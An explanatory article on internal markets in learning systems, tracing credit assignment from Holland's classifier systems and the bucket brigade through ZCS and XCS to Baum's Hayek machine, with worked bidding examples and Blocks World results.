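# Internal markets in learning systems: architectures whose parts bid, pay and trade, and whether they learn better

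## What does it mean for the parts of a learning system to trade?

An internal market is a set of rules by which the parts of one learning system pay one another, so that prices or accumulated money determine which parts act and which the system keeps. The parts may be if-then rules, small programs, artificial neurons, modules of a larger network, language models or anything else that can bid, pay and receive payment. The money is virtual and buys nothing outside the system. The idea goes back to the computer scientist John Holland's classifier systems, which were collections of competing rules. Researchers have recently revived it with language models, as Qi, Su and colleagues did in *Economy of Minds* (2026).

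Most of these systems address the problem of dividing credit for a result among the many parts that contributed to it.

### One reward, many steps

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that works by calling software tools, has to repair a faulty program. It reads files, runs tests and edits code for sixty turns, then receives a single score for whether the program works. Credit assignment means working out which turns deserve reward or blame. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on this problem in language models, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Methods that score only the whole run give every step the same credit, so in a failed run, a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as each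 of the dozens of correct actions after it.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from such scores, without a teacher to supply the right answers. The state is the current situation, here the code and the files around it. An action is what the system does in that state, and the reward is the score it gets back. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The value function gives the total future reward the system can expect from each state. A state can have a high value even if reaching it brings no immediate reward. For example, finding the faulty line earns no reward, but it makes the final reward much more likely.

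Temporal-difference learning estimates the future reward from each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state just left part of the way towards the sum of the reward received and the estimate for the new state. The system can therefore learn before an attempt ends, and over repeated attempts the effect of a late reward spreads back to earlier states.

Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, adjusts a neural network's weights to shrink the gap between its output and the desired output. It works back through the layers from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each weight would change that error.

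### The argument from dispersed knowledge

*Decentralized reinforcement learning* (Chang and Kaushik, 2020) compares the usual way of training a policy to a command economy. Training adjusts every parameter to serve one central objective, and credit has to travel through the whole system. In the paper's alternative, actions buy and sell states, and each action learns only from its own purchases and sales. The natural comparison for a market is a model or policy trained as a single whole on the entire task, which experimenters call a monolithic baseline.

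Hayek (1945) made an economic case for markets in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, arguing that an economy runs on knowledge "not given to anyone in its totality". Much of this knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship with room for more cargo, and it loses the detail that matters when it is turned into statistics for a central planner. Prices avoid this problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise on it, without needing to know whether a mine closed or a new use for tin appeared.

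Markets appeal to AI researchers because a learning system, like an economy, can consist of many parts with narrow views, none of which can do the whole task. Eric Baum named his market of simple programs the Hayek machine in the 1990s. Yilun Du, senior author on *Economy of Minds*, gives much the same reason in John's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (2026). Du says that agents have partial information and that prices let them tell each other which of them has useful tools.

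The analogy is weaker than it looks, at least for ordinary neural networks. Hayek's planner cannot get at the scattered knowledge, but the program that trains a network can read every weight in it, and backpropagation depends on that access. The argument is stronger when the units are programs or written instructions to a language model, which are hard to improve with calculus. Hayek also wrote that even a single mind with all the data would have to give each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance to the whole plan, because it could not rework every connection after each small change. A value function is a set of such numbers. On this reading, a learning system needs something like prices even when all its knowledge is accessible, and the open question is whether bidding is a good way to find them.

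### Five design choices

Internal markets differ, but every designer has to make the same five decisions. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) gives a general algorithm, the "deep market", in which all five are easy to see.

1. What the units are. In the deep market a unit is any function that takes in an observation of the state and returns an action and a bid, the amount it offers. A unit can be far too simple to do the whole task.
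2. What is for sale. The deep market sells the right to act in the current state and to collect whatever reward follows. In effect a unit buys the state, changes it and sells the result. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also sketch a "wide market", which splits the state into many goods so that each unit can buy only what it needs and several can work at once. The price of this is a harder calculation, since the system must find prices that balance supply and demand for all the goods together, and their sketch simply assumes a procedure that does so.
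3. How the market chooses a winner. Usually the highest bid wins, sometimes after a first check on which units are fit to act in the current state.
4. Who gets the money. In the deep market the winner pays the unit that acted just before it. This rule, which Holland introduced, is the bucket brigade. If the bid went to nobody, units early in a chain would earn nothing, because the reward arrives only at the end. Since the payment merely moves money from one unit to another, it also satisfies credit conservation: trade between units neither creates nor destroys money, and new money enters only as reward from outside.
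5. What wealth does. Wealth is a unit's running balance. In the deep market it caps the unit's bid, so a unit that keeps overpaying loses its power to win. Many designs also delete units that run out of money and charge rent, a regular levy on wealth, which slowly removes units that earn nothing.

### Two kinds of auction

The third choice requires a rule for what the winner pays as well as a way to pick the winner. Two types of auction recur in this literature. In both, bidders bid without seeing the other bids, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a Vickrey auction, named after the economist William Vickrey.

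The difference affects how much a bidder should offer. Suppose the right to act is worth 80 to one bidder, and a rival bids 60. In a first-price auction, the first bidder would win with a bid of 80 but make no profit, whereas a bid of 61 would still win and leave a profit of 19. It therefore gains by bidding less than its true valuation, which is called bid shading. But it doesn't know the rival's bid, and it loses if it shades too far. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), describes the best first-price bid as a balance between a lower price and a lower chance of winning, which depends on how everyone else bids.

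In a Vickrey auction the same bidder bids its true valuation of 80, pays the rival's bid of 60 and keeps 20. Any other winning bid would also leave 20, since the rival's bid sets the price. A bid below 60 would lose the auction and the profit of 20. Bidding above 80 changes the result only when the rival's bid falls between 80 and the bidder's own bid, and then the bidder wins at a loss. Bidding one's true valuation is therefore the best strategy whatever the others do, and Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) gives a one-paragraph proof.

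This result is not guaranteed to hold in an internal market. Vickrey assumed that one bidder's valuation carries no information about another's, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that this assumption is inappropriate for objects whose resale value is important. In a bucket brigade, a unit buys a state largely for its resale value, which is what the next unit will pay for it.

### A market of three units

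Let three units, A, B and C, act in turn. Only C's action brings a reward, and the reward is 100. Under the bucket brigade C pays its bid to B, B pays its bid to A, and A, with nobody before it, pays the house, an account that belongs to no unit. All bids start at 0. After each complete run, or episode, every unit moves its bid halfway towards what it has just taken in:

new bid = old bid + ½ × (income − old bid)

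In the first episode, C collects 100 and raises its bid to 50. B and A receive nothing, because C's and B's bids were still 0, so their own bids don't change. In the second episode, C pays B 50, B's bid rises to 25 and C's rises to 75. In the third, C pays B 75 and B pays A 25, so A's bid rises for the first time.

| After episode | A's bid | B's bid | C's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
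| 2 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 50 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 31.25 | 68.75 | 93.75 |
| 5 | 50 | 81.25 | 96.9 |
| 10 | 94.5 | 98.9 | 99.9 |

Value moves back one step per episode. All three bids approach 100, which is correct because each state leads to a reward of 100. No unit has information about the whole chain, and A never trades with C.

In the third episode, C pays 75 and collects 100, B pays 25 and collects 75, and A pays nothing and collects 25. Their profits of 25, 50 and 25 sum to the 100 that came from outside. As the bids rise, the profits shrink towards zero, and in the end almost the whole reward passes down the chain to the house. A unit seeking profit would have good reason to stop raising its bid well before then, but these three keep raising theirs because their bidding rule is fixed.

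The rule is temporal-difference learning in another dress. If V(s) is the estimated value of state s, r the reward, s′ the next state and α the size of the adjustment, the standard update without discounting of later rewards is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

If V(s) is the bid for the current state and V(s′) is the next unit's bid, the bracket is the unit's profit. The market therefore has the same strengths and drawbacks as this method. If each bid changes by half the profit, the *k*th unit from the end of the chain reaches a bid of 50 after exactly 2*k* − 1 episodes, all of which must succeed. The first unit in a chain of 64, about the length of the software runs above, needs 127 episodes.

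Competition lets the system choose between paths, which the update alone cannot do. Suppose a fourth unit, D, can act in B's place, and its action ends the episode at once with a reward of 60. After enough practice D bids close to 60 and B close to 100, so B wins and the system takes the better path. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make the general point that, at equilibrium, each unit does best to bid the value function and take the action of highest value. But the system may not reach this equilibrium. If D has already reached 60 while B is still at 0, B never wins, so it earns nothing and its bid never rises. Designers therefore have to force some trials, which Qi and colleagues do by setting each newcomer's bid slightly above the highest competing bid.

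### Coordinating units and training them

A, B and C act in the tenth episode exactly as they did in the first, and only their prices have improved. So a market can coordinate units well, putting the right one in charge at the right moment, without making any of them better at its work. The claim that a market trains units better than other methods do is separate and much stronger.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) provides evidence about coordination. Its agents shared one small language model whose weights never changed, so the model itself learned nothing. On a simulated news-research task, the market recovered 82% of the accuracy gain that a larger model offered over the small one working alone, at about a tenth of the larger model's cost. *Economy of Minds* combines coordination and credit assignment. During training, its auctions both choose which units act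 and distribute credit among them. At test time, Qi and colleagues freeze the population, stop all payments and use the auction only to choose which units act. A high test score could therefore come from the way the auction picks units, the earlier selection among them, or both.

To support the training claim, an experiment has to give the market and its rivals the same data and computation, and the rivals should include a strong monolithic model. *Economy of Minds* had not yet been tested this way in August 2026, when John reported that the team planned to compare a larger group of agents with a better-trained single model and with a single model given more computation per problem, all on equal budgets. Theory also gives some reason to expect the market to do worse. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, who favour markets, concede that blindly trying out large classes of simple agents is less efficient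 than backpropagation, which uses gradients to guide the search. A unit's loss shows that it paid more than it earned, but not which way to change it.

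## How did the first internal economies assign credit, and why did most researchers move on?

John Holland, who invented the genetic algorithm, built his first rule-learning program with Judith Reitman in 1978. The program recorded every rule that had acted since the last reward and adjusted all of them when the next reward came. In 1980 Holland replaced this record with trade between rules that act one after another. The new design, now known as a learning classifier system, remained the standard for many years, according to Bull's *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014).

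### Rules, messages and bids

A classifier system is made up of if-then rules called classifiers. Each has a condition and an action, written as short strings of 0s, 1s and wildcards. The wildcard # matches either digit, so the condition 1#1 fits both 101 and 111.

Stewart Wilson gave a concrete example in Grefenstette's *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (1985), an artificial animal that searches a grid for food and senses the eight squares around it. Two digits describe each square, with 11 for food, 01 for an obstacle and 00 for open ground. Under one rule, the animal steps east if there is food to the east, an obstacle to the north-east, open ground to the south and south-west, and anything but food in the other four squares. The rule's condition contains five wildcards, so it matches 32 input strings.

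Holland's full design also had a message list, a shared noticeboard that let rules react to each other as well as to the outside world. It works in cycles:

1. The system posts a description of the environment on the list, next to the messages that rules left there in the previous cycle.
2. Every rule whose condition fits the list makes a bid.
3. The highest bidders win and post their own messages. Some messages trigger an outside action, such as a step east.
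4. Each winner pays its bid to the rules whose messages satisfied its condition.
5. If the environment gives a reward, the rules active at that moment share it.

Holland called a rule's wealth its strength. In the version that Bull gives, the bid is

bid = β × specificity × strength

where specificity is the fraction of the condition that is not wildcards and β is a constant well below 1. Holland included specificity on the broad assumption that a rule which demands more information is more likely to be relevant. After a win, the rule's strength S changes as follows:

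new S = old S − bid − tax + payments from the next rules + reward

Holland's 1985 paper has no tax, but many later versions charge one so that rules which match often and rarely win gradually fade.

Suppose β is 1/8 and a rule has strength 160 and a condition that is half specific. The rule bids 1/8 × 1/2 × 160 = 10. If two rules supplied the messages it needed, each receives 5. If the rules that use its own message then pay it 14, its strength becomes 160 − 10 + 14 = 164, ignoring tax. Strength stops changing when income equals the bid. If a rule bids a fraction k of its strength, its bid changes by k times the gap between income and bid, so k also sets how fast the rule learns. The three-unit example followed the same formula, with k = ½.

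From time to time a genetic algorithm breeds new rules. It picks strong rules as parents, cuts their strings at a random point, swaps the pieces, occasionally flips a digit, and replaces weak rules with the offspring. Strength therefore determines which rules breed as well as which rules act.

David Goldberg tested such a system on a simulated gas pipeline, in work that also appears in Grefenstette's volume. The system chose flow rates and had to raise an alarm when the pipe leaked. It did better than random choice, and better still with the genetic algorithm. Without the genetic algorithm, it caught a larger share of the leaks, but only because it raised so many false alarms. These results are good evidence for the genetic algorithm but weak evidence for the bucket brigade, since both versions used the same payments. A trainer also scored every action immediately, so credit never had to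 pass back through a long chain of rules.

### Where the credit went wrong

By 1989, when Wilson and Goldberg published a critical review of the field, researchers had tried many modifications, but Bull writes that the behaviour Holland had envisaged was still hard to get. Schmidhuber noted in *A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks* (1989) that nobody had proved that the bucket brigade must work as desired.

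Holland acknowledged that credit moves back along a chain by only one rule per run, as in the three-unit example. Small bids slow it further. If every rule bids an eighth of its strength, the tenth rule from the end needs nearly 80 successful runs to reach half its final bid.

Holland's answer was a "bridging" rule, which stays active throughout a plan. His example is a "going home" rule that switches on when the journey starts and is still on at arrival. It shares in the reward at the end, so on the next journey it can immediately pay the rule that started the plan. But it gets its share for being active when the reward arrives, whether or not it helped.

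Other rules could benefit from the same weakness. Holland considered a rule that posts a useful message without doing the work that should accompany it. When this rule acts alone, it loses money, because the next rule also needs the environment to be in the right state and so doesn't buy. But when another active rule does the work, the buyer pays both. A payment of 10 is split into 5 for each, so the working rule loses half its income. Holland mentioned this case but left it out of his illustration.

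Overgeneral rules caused a different error. Suppose two situations occur equally often. In situation X, going left earns 1,000. In situation Y, going left earns nothing and going right earns 300. A rule that always goes left earns 500 on average and bids accordingly, so in Y it outbids the correct rule, which can never earn more than 300. A specialist for X might outbid the general rule there and cut off its income. But in systems where all rules behind the winning action share the payment, the general rule keeps earning money in X and spending it in Y.

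Holland expected general rules to serve as defaults, with more specific rules outbidding them in exceptional cases, but his formula makes this arrangement unstable. If a correct action earns 100 and a wrong one earns nothing, a default that is right 80% of the time ends up bidding about 80. An exception rule that is always right ends up bidding close to 100, so it takes over the cases the default gets wrong. The default then wins only when it is right, so its income and bid also rise towards 100, and it starts to win some of the exceptions again. Specificity gives the exception rule no lasting advantage, because every rule's bid ends up equal to its income. Making bids depend on specificity also distorts breeding. If two rules have the same income, the one that bids half as large a fraction of its strength ends up twice as strong, so the genetic algorithm selects it more often.

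Breeding rules with a genetic algorithm also conflicted with trading between them. Rules in a chain depend on each other, but the algorithm makes them compete for places in the population, and losing one can ruin the rest. Wilson and Goldberg suggested linking rules into "corporations". Bull reports that he and Tomlinson later had some success with this idea.

### Schmidhuber's conserved money

In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber designed apparently the first economy to conserve credit. Only outside reward and consumption could change the total. Units competed to act, and their actions could include creating other units, connecting them and assigning them credit.

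Conservation matters much more when units set their own payments than in Holland's system, where a formula fixes every bid. If paying doesn't reduce the payer's balance, two units can credit each other with 100 every round. Both grow rich without producing anything, and they soon outbid the units that do useful work. If every payment comes out of the payer's balance, the pair gains nothing by trading back and forth, and can get richer only by bringing in reward or selling something to a unit outside the pair.

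Schmidhuber objected that Holland's economy could create money from nothing. In Holland's 1985 description, bidding does not add money, because the suppliers receive what the buyer pays. Breeding is a more likely source, because a new rule starts with some strength, and the total rises unless its parents give up the same amount.

Conserving money in trades does not ensure that the right unit receives it. The idle rule collects 5 for doing nothing, even though the trade conserves money. Schmidhuber's 1987 work also did not show that conservation improves learning. He obtained a few results with a simple version and judged the computers of the time far too weak for the self-referential learning he wanted. In 1989, he applied the principle to networks of neurons.

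### From earnings to accuracy

Wilson simplified Holland's design in 1994. His "zeroth-level" classifier system, ZCS, has no message list. All the rules that match the current situation and recommend the chosen action are paid together, while matching rules that recommended something else pay a tax. If S is the total strength of the rules behind the current action, S′ the total behind the next action and r the reward, the update is

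S ← S + β [r + γS′ − S]

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each payment as it passes back. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates a value Q for each action *a* in each state *s*:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning differs from ZCS mainly by using the value of the best action available in the next state, rather than the value of the action actually chosen there. ZCS also stores its values in rules that may each cover many states, while basic Q-learning keeps a separate value for each state and action.

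Discounting solved a problem Wilson had noticed in his artificial animal, where nothing favoured the quickest route to food. Without a discount, the first rule on a three-step path and the first on a ten-step path are both eventually worth the full reward, say 1,000. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, they are worth 810 and 387. But a tenth of every payment then disappears, so the economy no longer conserves money.

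Wilson's XCS, published in 1995, made a bigger break. Each rule has a prediction *p* of the payoff and a running estimate ε of its error:

p ← p + β (R − p)

ε ← ε + β (|R − p| − ε)

Here R is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, as in Q-learning. A rule whose error ε is below a small threshold ε₀ has an accuracy of 1. Above the threshold, its accuracy is α(ε₀/ε)^ν, where the constants α and ν make accuracy fall steeply as error grows. The rule's fitness, which governs breeding, follows its accuracy relative to the other rules that recommend the same action.

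The rule that always goes left predicts 500 and is wrong by 500 every time. If ε₀ is 10, α is 0.1 and ν is 5, its accuracy is about 3 in 10 billion, while the rule that correctly predicts 300 has an accuracy of 1. Under Holland's scheme, the first rule would have been the stronger parent.

XCS still passes value from each step back to the one before, so it has something like prices. But no rule loses money when it passes value on, and income no longer decides which rules survive. Holland and Reitman's 1978 program had already penalised rules that predicted more reward than they received. Bull thinks that dropping this emphasis on accurate prediction was perhaps the most significant change Holland made when he introduced the bucket brigade.

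XCS also handles generality better. It breeds rules only within the group that matches the current situation, but chooses rules to delete from the whole population. If two rules are equally accurate, the more general one matches more often, gets more chances to breed and gradually replaces the other.

### Results in mazes

Small mazes became the usual test. In a typical set-up, from *Tournament selection in zeroth-level classifier systems based on average reward reinforcement* (2016), a simulated animal makes 12,000 attempts to reach food, each from a random starting square and limited to 500 steps. It receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching the food and nothing otherwise. The score is the average number of steps to food at the end of training.

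*Learning classifier systems with memory condition to solve non-Markov problems* (2012) compared XCS with XCSMD, a version that adds memory. These are some of the results, in average steps:

| Maze | Best possible | XCS | XCSMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woods1 | 1.69 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| MiyazakiA | 3.05 | 3.16 | 3.08 |
| Littman57 | 3.71 | 4.94 | 3.95 |
| Maze7 | 4.33 | failed | 4.33 |
| MazeF4 | 4.50 | failed | 4.55 |
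| Woods101 | 2.90 | failed | 3.00 |

XCS is almost perfect in Woods1, where the animal can always tell from its surroundings what to do. It fails in the last three mazes because some squares look the same but require different moves. Holland's message list could in principle have supplied the memory needed to tell these squares apart, but Wilson had removed it to simplify the system. These failures are therefore not evidence about whether accuracy is a better basis for selection than earnings.

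The case against earnings rested largely on ZCS, which did well in its first tests but fell short of the optimum. In 1995 tests that required increasingly long chains of actions, overgeneral rules sometimes made its performance collapse. But some of the shortfall came from Wilson's parameter settings. With other settings, ZCS reached the optimum in Woods1 and in Woods14, a corridor maze that needs long chains of moves. Bull adds that ZCS appears particularly sensitive to some of its parameters, a practical drawback, but that it beat XCS on some noisy tasks. A likely reason is that random variation in the reward makes even a good rule look inaccurate.

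Earnings could also work well when every answer was rewarded immediately, because no rule had to pay another for making its turn possible. NEWBOOLE, a 1990 system of this kind, rewarded every matching rule that gave the right answer, and it learned two small logic tasks faster than a neural network trained with backpropagation. In a later comparison, it was competitive with XCS on a set of yes-or-no classification tasks.

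### One failed design or a failed idea?

One experiment did get a bucket brigade to work, after changing how it calculated the strength of each rule. In 1990 the economists Ramon Marimon, Ellen McGrattan and Thomas Sargent simulated traders whose decisions came from classifier systems. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a lecture that rebuilds their experiments, explains that each trader had separate rules for exchanging and consuming goods. A consumption rule paid the exchange rule that had obtained the good, and the next exchange rule paid that consumption rule. Holland had defined strength as a running total of receipts and payments. The economists used a running average instead, which allowed strength to settle. Trading then converged on an equilibrium that theorists had already worked out, in which some traders accept a good they never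 consume because they can trade it later.

This chain had only two kinds of decision and frequent payoffs, so it was a much easier problem than a long maze. Still, the result suggests that part of the trouble came from Holland's accounting method. A designer could also change the sharing of payments and the use of strength for breeding while keeping the trade between rules. XCS changed all of this at once, so its success does not show which change was needed.

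The evidence is stronger against using wealth as the only measure of a rule's worth. A rule can be rich because it acts in a lucrative situation, shares in the reward for other rules' work or bids a small fraction of its strength, and none of these makes it a good parent for new rules. The episode offers almost no evidence against markets in which units choose their own bids, because Holland's rules could not choose theirs.

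Classifier systems are still in use, mostly in forms that descend from XCS. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) describes XCSF, a version for approximating mathematical functions, as one of the most successful of its type. Each XCSF rule fits a simple linear model to one region of the input. Some people value the rules because they are readable. A classification study in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) notes that a user can trace each prediction back to the rules behind it, and lists robot control and anomaly detection among the applications. Much current work concerns how to write a rule's condition, as in *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) and *Fuzzy-UCS Revisited* (2025), which lets the system adapt the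 form of its rules as it learns.

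## Can a market of simple programs learn to plan?

Eric Baum, of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, thought that Holland's economy had failed because it let rules make money without helping the system. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), he proposed a replacement, the Hayek machine, and tested it on block-stacking puzzles, a standard test of planning. By 2000 there were three more versions, each with a different programming language for its units. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes the third version, Hayek3, in the most detail.

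### Buying and selling the world

A unit in Hayek3 is a short computer program with a balance of money. One unit at a time owns the whole world, meaning the puzzle in its current state. Only the owner can change the puzzle, sell it or collect a reward from it. Ownership passes from unit to unit in a series of auctions:

1. Each unit runs its program on a copy of the puzzle. The program makes some moves and returns a number, which serves as an estimate of what the resulting position is worth.
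2. The unit bids this number, or all its wealth if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner and makes its moves on the real puzzle.
4. The new owner keeps any reward that follows and receives the winning bid in the next auction.

This is a first-price auction combined with Holland's bucket brigade. Unlike Holland's rules, each unit computes its own bid, and its wealth only limits how high that bid can be. The current owner can also bid, and if it wins, it pays itself, so it never has to sell for less than its own estimate.

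Baum and Durdanovic give the record of one solved puzzle from Rush Hour, a game in which the player slides cars out of the way to free a marked car. Four units shared the work, and the solution earned a reward of 13. The profits below follow from the bids and leave out taxes:

| Auction | Winner | Bid | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.75 | 0.62 |
| 2 | A1011 | 7.37 | 1.84 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.21 | 4.53 |
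| 4 and 5 | A1198 | 13.74, then 13.85 | −0.74 |

The bids rose as the solution got closer, as the values from a good value function would. Program A1198 won the bidding twice in a row, paid itself the second time, and lost money because it had overestimated the reward, though it was making a profit on other puzzles. When the system failed to solve a puzzle, the bids stayed low throughout.

Trying out moves on a copy of a puzzle is easy, because the computer can simulate the rules exactly. In most practical settings, a system of this kind would also need a way to predict the results of its actions.

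### Entry, tax and bankruptcy

Hayek3 starts with a single hand-written unit called Seed, which never bids and only creates units with random code. At first new units need no money, so they can multiply freely until one happens to solve a problem. After that, each new unit needs a starting stake equal to the largest reward, which is enough to make any sensible bid. In runs with rewards of up to 200, the stake was 200.

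In each auction, a unit with more than ten times the stake of a new unit creates a mutated copy of itself and pays the copy's stake from its own balance. In return, the parent gets a tenth of the copy's profits plus a small fixed sum. The copy's own code sets its bid, so a mutation can change what the copy does, how it values the result, or both.

Each unit also pays a tax of about a millionth for every instruction it executes. All units run their programs to bid, so even those that never win pay the tax. Hayek3 deletes a unit once its wealth falls below its original stake and returns what is left to its parent. A parent therefore loses very little on a bad child that never wins an auction, but can lose a lot on one that wins by overbidding.

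Baum and Durdanovic chose most of these numbers by hand and found that the results did not depend much on them. Performance hardly changed when the parent's share of profits varied between zero and a quarter. But a tax above one hundred-thousandth per instruction took so much money out of the economy that learning could not start.

### How a unit can profit by doing harm

Baum thought a learning economy needed three rules: everything has an owner, all sales are voluntary, and trade conserves money. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Miller and Drexler had already proposed using markets to organise large software systems, and Baum and Durdanovic cite them for these rules.

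Under these rules, a unit can make money in two ways. It can increase the reward that comes in from the world, or it can trade with units that sell too cheaply or pay too much. Those units eventually go bankrupt, so in the long run only the first way remains.

If sales aren't voluntary, a unit can also profit by doing damage. Suppose a competent unit bids 90 for the current position and a clumsy unit bids 10. The clumsy unit's moves would spoil the position, so the next buyer would pay only 12. If the highest bid always wins, the clumsy unit never gets to act. But if the system draws the winner by lottery, with chances proportional to the bids, the clumsy unit wins one time in ten. It then pays 10, sells the spoiled position for 12 and makes a profit of 2, while the previous owner has to accept 10 for something worth 90. Every payment conserves money, yet the clumsy unit gets richer each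 time it does damage and may eventually produce offspring.

Breaking the rule on money causes a different problem. Suppose each newcomer's stake of 20 comes from outside the economy instead of from its parent. Newcomers have random code, and some will bid 20 for a worthless position. An established unit can profit by moving the puzzle into such positions and selling them. Every sale is voluntary, but each buyer goes bankrupt, another arrives with a new 20, and the puzzle goes unsolved. If parents had to provide the stakes, they would lose 20 on each such child and soon be unable to afford more.

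Holland's classifier systems violated the ownership principle because every active rule shared in the reward, even one whose action had reduced it. Baum compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding animals.

In some of Baum and Durdanovic's runs, money could enter the economy without a problem being solved, either by design or because of a bug. The units soon came to earn money this way and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. Baum and Durdanovic give no scores for these runs, but their theory predicts this failure. In another test, they replaced the highest-bid rule with a lottery, which Wilson had used in ZCS. The system then never solved problems of more than six blocks and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

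The lottery test is harder to interpret because a lottery leads to bad decisions as well as distorting payments. Hayek3 often had around a thousand units with similar bids, so the best of them would have won only about one time in a thousand. Performance would have suffered even if every unit had received the right credit. A fairer test would have used the lottery during training, then let the highest bidder win when measuring performance.

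Baum's formal result, published in 1998, assumes that the units are rational, though possibly limited in computing power, but real Hayek machines start with random code. For these, Baum offered a conjecture and two working programs. Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007) quotes part of Baum's abstract, which compares the result to the first theorem of welfare economics. That theorem says that a competitive market, under certain conditions, leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. The Salon, a reading group, also discussed agents with "good insights but bad business sense". In Hayek3, a unit that makes excellent moves but undervalues them never wins an auction, so the system loses its skill.

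### Copying a stack of blocks

The main test was Blocks World. Each problem has four stacks of coloured blocks. The first is a template of *n* blocks, which the system can look at but not touch. The other three hold a matching set of *n* blocks, arranged at random. The system moves one block at a time from the top of one stack to the top of another. It has to build a copy of the template on the second stack and then declare that it has finished. With only three stacks to use, it often has to move several blocks out of the way to reach the one it needs, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

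A correct copy earns a reward of *n*, and anything else earns nothing. The attempt fails after 10*n* log₂ *k* actions, where *k* is the number of colours. For 200 blocks in three colours, this limit is about 3,170 actions, while the best method Baum and Durdanovic knew of needs about 1,270. There are 3²⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁵, possible templates of this size, so the system has to learn a general procedure.

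Hayek3 received no reward for partial progress, but it was helped by training that began with one-block problems and moved to larger ones only as it succeeded. Its programs were expressions like those of the programming language Lisp, and could use arithmetic, conditions and loops, as well as instructions to look at a block, pick one up, put one down and declare the problem solved. In some runs, Baum and Durdanovic added a ready-made function called NumCorrect, which counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy already match the template.

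With NumCorrect, Hayek3 learned to solve 100-block problems almost every time. The best run solved almost 90% of 200-block problems in three colours. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz Pentium II, after which a new 200-block problem took a few seconds. On a problem of that size, hundreds of units acted one after another, each making tens of moves, and the reward came only at the end. Classifier systems had rarely maintained stable chains of more than a few rules.

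The units had specialised in three kinds of work. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy, "stackers" tried to add correct ones, and "closers" declared the problem solved. Most bids came to roughly

bid = A × NumCorrect + B

where NumCorrect is the count after the unit's own moves, and A and B are nearly constant for each unit. Cleaners had a positive B, so they won at the start, when few blocks were correct and everyone else bid low. Once the wrong blocks were gone, the stacker that added the most correct blocks won each auction. When the copy was complete, any further move would have spoiled it, and a closer won. No unit had a plan for the whole problem.

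The method failed when the next block lay under five or ten others and no stacker could dig it out, which happens more often with more colours. With 10 or 20 colours, Hayek3 needed up to 3,000 units and reliably solved problems with up to 50 blocks.

### How much help did it need?

Without NumCorrect, Hayek3 built an approximate version of the function and solved problems of about 50 blocks. To find the exact version, it needed a special instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code. This let a unit keep a partial improvement that a later mutation could make permanent. But the function it built took hundreds of instructions to run, so learning was about 100 times slower, and after a week the system reliably solved only 20-block problems.

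The first Hayek machine used if-then rules similar to Holland's and could solve large problems only if it received a reward for every step that brought the solution closer. Baum and Durdanovic blame this on the rule language. In a Hayek machine, a unit survives only if the next unit usually bids more than it did. A human programmer would often give an urgent rule, such as one that clears away wrong blocks, a high bid so that it acts first. But the next unit may bid less, because the solution is still far off, and the urgent rule then goes bankrupt. Some good programs therefore cannot survive in the economy. Hayek3's units can compute a different bid for each position, which makes this problem easier to avoid.

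The second machine used code resembling a computer's machine language. *Toward Code Evolution By Artificial Economies* (Baum and Durdanovic, 1998) reported that it solved Blocks World problems more effectively than the two rival methods they tested. By 2000, Baum and Durdanovic called the language ineffective and incomprehensible to humans. The fourth machine, Hayek4, used rules that match and rewrite strings of symbols. They reported that it learned a program for Blocks World problems of any size.

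### The rival methods

The appendix to the 2000 paper compares Hayek3 with other ways of learning the same task. One was temporal-difference learning with a neural network that estimated the value of each position. Another was genetic programming, which applies a genetic algorithm to whole programs. Hill climbing makes random changes to one program and keeps the improvements. These were the best results:

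| Method | Largest problems solved |
|---|---|
| Hayek3 with NumCorrect | 200 blocks, almost 90% of the time |
| Hayek3 without NumCorrect | about 50 blocks |
| Temporal-difference learning with NumCorrect | about 8 blocks |
| Temporal-difference learning without NumCorrect | 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming | 4 blocks, 30% of the time |
| Hill climbing | about 4 blocks |

The temporal-difference results come from an easier version of the task, in which the experimenters ended the attempt as soon as the copy was correct. Genetic programming also did slightly better in this version, solving 80% of four-block problems and 30% of five-block problems.

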